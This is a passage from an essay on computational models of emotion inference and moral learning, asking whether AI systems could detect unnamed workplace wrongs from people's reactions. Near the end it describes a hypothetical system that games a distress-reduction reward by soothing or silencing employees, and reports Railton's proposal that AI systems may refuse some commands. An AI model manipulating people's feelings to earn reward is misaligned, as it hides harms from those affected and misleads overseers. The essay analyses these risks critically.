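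In their experiments, a woman named Grace learns that a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. She may want him to live or to die, and she may believe he was on that plane or on a safe one. Participants learned what happened to John, saw a photograph of Grace's reaction, and judged what she had wanted and believed. They could tell what she wanted, but they rated the right combination of belief and desire above all the others in only two of the eight versions. When they also saw her face before she knew the outcome, they did so in all eight.

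In other experiments, Grace caused the outcome herself by putting a white powder in a colleague's coffee. If her action was unlikely for someone with her belief and desire, people failed to work out what she believed even when they saw both reactions. Across all the experiments, the formula's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.95 or higher.

A raw score could be the same whether Grace is unhappy because John died or because he survived, and only a model of her desires would distinguish the two. Comparing two reactions could also help in the invented office. If an employee looks pleased while her manager praises her and her face falls when he makes his request, she probably minds the request, not the attention. If she squirms from the first compliment, she may only be embarrassed.

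The formula assumes that observers read the emotion in Grace's face correctly. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, give a version that allows for doubt:

P(b, d | x, o) ∝ P(b, d) × Σₑ P(x | e) P(e | b, d, o)

Here x is the expression and e is the emotion, which nobody can see. For each possible emotion, the model multiplies the probability that this belief, desire and outcome would produce it by the probability that someone who felt it would make this face. It then adds up the results. The model can use the second probability, P(x | e), to account for people hiding their feelings. For example, angry people often smile at their bosses.

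If smiles are weak evidence, though, the system's initial assumptions matter more. Suppose it starts with an 80% probability that a woman welcomes her boss's hand on her shoulder. Suppose also that 90% of women who welcomed it would smile, and that 60% of those who didn't would smile out of politeness. If she smiles, the probability that she welcomes it rises to 86%. Had the system started at 50%, her smile would have raised it only to 60%. A community that expects women to be flattered would presumably give the system the higher starting probability.

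In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) modeled more complicated social emotions using the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two players secretly choose to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, he takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. From a player's choice, the model infers how much he cares about money, about being left worse off than the other player, about taking more than his share, and about how all this looks to the audience. It then calculates how the result compares with what he wanted, what he expected, and what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. It uses these comparisons to predict 20 emotions, including envy, guilt and gratitude.

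Houlihan and colleagues fitted the last step to the predictions of 554 people and tested the model on predictions from another 1,512. Agreement was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, and fell to 0.66 when they removed everything except money from the model. Observers expected a player to feel about as much joy at splitting a pot as at stealing all of it, which no model based only on money could capture. If people's emotions do depend on fairness and betrayal, their reactions may contain information about how they think others have treated them.

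But the model predicts what observers *expect* players to feel, and Houlihan and colleagues did not test whether the observers were right. Given only a photograph and a short description, observers expected a software engineer to feel more envy than a city councilman who had made the same choice and suffered the same betrayal. A model fitted to their guesses learns their stereotypes, so one fitted to the guesses of Raquel's friends would predict that she was delighted.

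The model can also attribute only the desires its designers gave it, which concern money, equality and reputation and don't include the wish to be free to say no. A language model could draw on a much wider range of desires, but it would have learned about them from what people have written, and people write little about things they cannot describe. Researchers have begun to test language models with benchmarks like *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) and *CAREBench* (2026).

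Ong and colleagues distinguish between being angry, being angry at a bad outcome, and being angry at the unfair process that led to it. People act differently in each state. To represent the last one, a model has to specify what the anger is about as well as how strong it is. Ong and colleagues think the usual kind of Bayesian model cannot do this, though more flexible programs might. For an unnamed wrong, the model would also need a way to represent an unfair process that nobody has defined.

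A system could still notice that its model is missing something. Suppose it expects an employee to be pleased after her manager praises her, and instead she looks trapped. The mismatch suggests that the model leaves out some desire or fact, and the system can detect the mismatch without knowing what is left out. Infants seem to do something similar. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, infants aged 12 to 18 months looked longer at an improbable event than at a probable one, but this difference shrank greatly or disappeared if they had seen someone else look surprised. They had apparently used that person's surprise to change their own expectations. Looking for such mismatches seems the most promising way to use these models to detect unnamed wrongs.

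### Railton on learning from feeling

The philosopher Peter Railton offers a more general reason for optimism. In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), he argues that the affective system is a flexible learning system that keeps updating its estimates of how good or bad various possibilities are. Many psychologists have instead described moral intuitions as quick, automatic reactions that work like alarms. In Railton's main example, which is fictional, a defense lawyer with a strong case has a growing sense that she is losing the jury. She drops her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. She could not have explained the feeling at first, but it came from years of experience with juries.

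In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) describes how learners build a model of the world that goes beyond their experience by constantly predicting what will happen and correcting their mistakes. When rats rest after exploring a maze, for example, their brains replay routes through it and begin to construct shortcuts they have never taken. Railton thinks children learn about people in much the same way, by predicting who will help, who will harm and how others will feel. They need no special moral faculty for this, and what they learn can depart from their community's norms. He explicitly says that moral learning can produce new moral concepts.

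On this view, Wood and the women around her were learners whose predictions kept going wrong. A woman who expects a senior colleague to treat her as a colleague, and repeatedly finds that he doesn't, has a reason to form a new category for what he is doing. She may still mind his behavior after it stops surprising her. Railton cites recordings from single neurons in monkeys, which suggest that the brain tracks an option's risk and reward separately. A learner that does this could predict an event with complete confidence and still count it as bad.

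Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that AI systems could learn in a similar way without feeling anything. Language programs have learned much of grammar from large amounts of text, without anyone programming in the rules. Perhaps a system could likewise extract the features that matter ethically from records of how people treat each other. Railton points out that a program could translate "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?", rather than "the snows of previous years", without feeling any nostalgia.

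The psychologist Joshua Greene accepts most of Railton's account of learning but is less hopeful about the results. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017), he argues that good intuitions require both representative data and a good trainer, meaning a source of feedback that reflects the values we want the learner to have. For example, someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but not on the ice in Manitoba. She also needs an instructor who has taught her which fish are worth catching, however many she has seen.

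Both requirements may go unmet when a wrong has no name. The people who suffered most may have left, which would make the data unrepresentative, and the community providing the feedback does not yet recognize the wrong. Greene thinks bad training is especially likely where groups disagree about morality, since each group's feedback may reinforce its own attitudes. In the office that is uneasy about its gay colleague, for example, even a flexible and efficient learner would learn the prejudice.

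Railton acknowledges that what people learn implicitly is "hostage to the quality of one's learning environment". *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* uses this point against philosophers who appeal to their intuitions in arguments. It concludes that they still have to give reasons for trusting those intuitions, however sophisticated the process that produced them.

Railton's remedy is for people to discuss their intuitions, and he describes informal polls of his students. He asked whether a self-driving car should swerve into a wall to avoid five pedestrians if this would kill its rider, and 38% said yes. He then asked whose point of view they had taken when they imagined such emergencies, and about two-thirds said they had pictured themselves inside the car. After seeing that result, 57% said the car should swerve, and a week later 63% did.

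The classes had fewer than 40 students, who may have guessed the point their teacher wanted to make. Still, the polls suggest that a reaction can depend on whose position someone imagines. People who watch a manager praise an employee and ask her to give up her day off may picture themselves as the manager, who is short of staff. A system that recorded only their first reactions would learn how the request looks to him.

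### People who show no reaction

The system can use some victims' reactions to learn something about victims who do not react. In the invented office, it could apply the pattern it found in the 60 distressed episodes to the 40 calm ones. Similarly, it might learn from patients who were angry when they discovered that doctors had used their tissue without asking, and apply what it learned to patients who, like Lacks, never found out.

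A system trained on reactions can register an unnamed wrong only if some victims react and the system has records of their reactions. The widows Amartya Sen describes had nearly all come to accept poor health, so a system would have had few complaints to generalize from. Hens react, but someone has to put a camera in the barn and treat what it records as relevant. Whoever makes these choices decides whose reactions count, usually before any learning begins.

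If the employees who mind the requests most resign, those who remain will show less distress. The 60 distressed episodes might fall to 30 the following year even though the managers had not changed. To avoid mistaking this for improvement, a system would have to treat resignations as reactions too, but most people who resign have nothing to complain about.

### Detecting distress and recognizing a wrong

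Suppose the system finds that employees become distressed after being praised in public and asked for something. That alone does not show that anyone has been wronged, since people also get upset when they fail a fairly graded exam.

Railton describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect *and respond appropriately to* the features of a situation that matter ethically. This requires more than detection but does not require feeling. We could test the system for this capacity by changing the facts, and a system that could only match faces would fail. It should still object to the manager's method if the employee is cheerful about it, but should not object if she is upset only because it is raining on the day she agreed to work. It should also notice that a teacher who praises a shy student before asking him to give a speech may be doing something similar.

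A system that passed these tests would have something like a concept of this pressure, and might have it before anyone in the office did. But we could only judge whether it had passed if we already had some idea of the right answers. If we didn't recognize the wrong either, we might mistake a correct answer for an error. If someone had run such a system at Cornell in 1973 and it had objected to the professor's jokes, its engineers might well have treated the objection as an error and trained the system to stop making it.

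### A reward or a reason to ask

A company could use reactions in two very different ways. It could reward its system for reducing distress, or use the system to find where people are distressed and then ask them why.

The reward is flawed because the system could earn most of it without preventing any wrongs. In the invented office, employees at first show distress in 150 episodes. If the managers stopped using the unnamed pressure, the number would fall to about 100, since some of those employees would have been distressed about something else. If the pressure continued but employees learned to hide their feelings, so that only 20 of the 100 pressured episodes showed distress, the number would fall to 110, and the system would earn four-fifths of the reward. It might bring this about by telling employees that the request is really a compliment, much as Raquel's friends might have told her.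 In the other version of the office, it could earn the full reward by advising the gay employee to stop mentioning his husband.

This problem goes beyond the flattery and manipulation that engineers have already seen in chatbots, because the employees' distress is also evidence of what is wrong. Once the system has soothed or silenced them, nobody can use their reactions to find out what that was. Soothing is often kind, as when a nurse comforts a baby after a vaccination, but a system that has learned only to reduce distress will treat the baby and the pressured employee alike.

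Engineers can avoid much of this by training a system to predict distress without rewarding it for reducing distress, so that it earns no reward by changing how people feel. It can report that an unusual number of employees are unhappy after a certain kind of request, and leave people to find out why. Its reports then play the role Michael Brady gives to emotions, which is to make someone look for reasons.

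False alarms are much less serious if they lead to a conversation rather than to discipline. If the company disciplined a manager after each of the 150 distressed episodes, it would be wrong about the pressure in 90 of them. If someone talked to the employees instead, those 90 mistakes would lead only to 90 extra conversations, and a few conversations about each pattern might be enough. An employee might say that after such praise she could not refuse without looking like a fraud. She would have described the wrong without naming it, and if others said the same, they could start to look for a name. In the other office, employees asked what was so bad about hearing of a colleague's husband might find that they had no answer.

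Asking can fail too. If the system sent its report to a personnel office like the one that threatened Lou Edelman with a lawsuit, the employees would be worse off. In an office where everyone disapproved of gay people, the person asking the questions might find the staff's unease reasonable. That person therefore has to be independent of the managers and speak to the gay employee as well as his colleagues.

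Railton proposes something similar for AI systems. He thinks a system should be somewhat uncertain about the goals people give it, so that it can suspend a goal or seek more information and advice when evidence of harm builds up. He compares this to the way three- and four-year-olds question an adult's rule they think is harmful or unfair. He would give systems more independence than a program that only writes reports, including the ability to refuse some commands.

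Anthropic publishes a constitution describing the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. In the January 2026 version, it asks Claude to take moral intuitions seriously "as data points even when they resist systematic justification". Raquel's sense that something was not ok would qualify as evidence to weigh along with other evidence, even though she could not have justified it. This is guidance on how Claude should reason, not a plan to reward it for changing how people feel.

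Anthropic also wants Claude to keep a strong default toward conventional behavior and to respect the basic values most people share. This protects people when a model's reasoning leads it to a terrible conclusion. It also limits what a model could do about an unnamed wrong, because there is no convention against it yet. If Claude handled the schedule in the invented office, it should probably not overrule a manager because of a pattern in people's faces. But before changing the employee's day off, it could ask her privately whether she had felt free to refuse.
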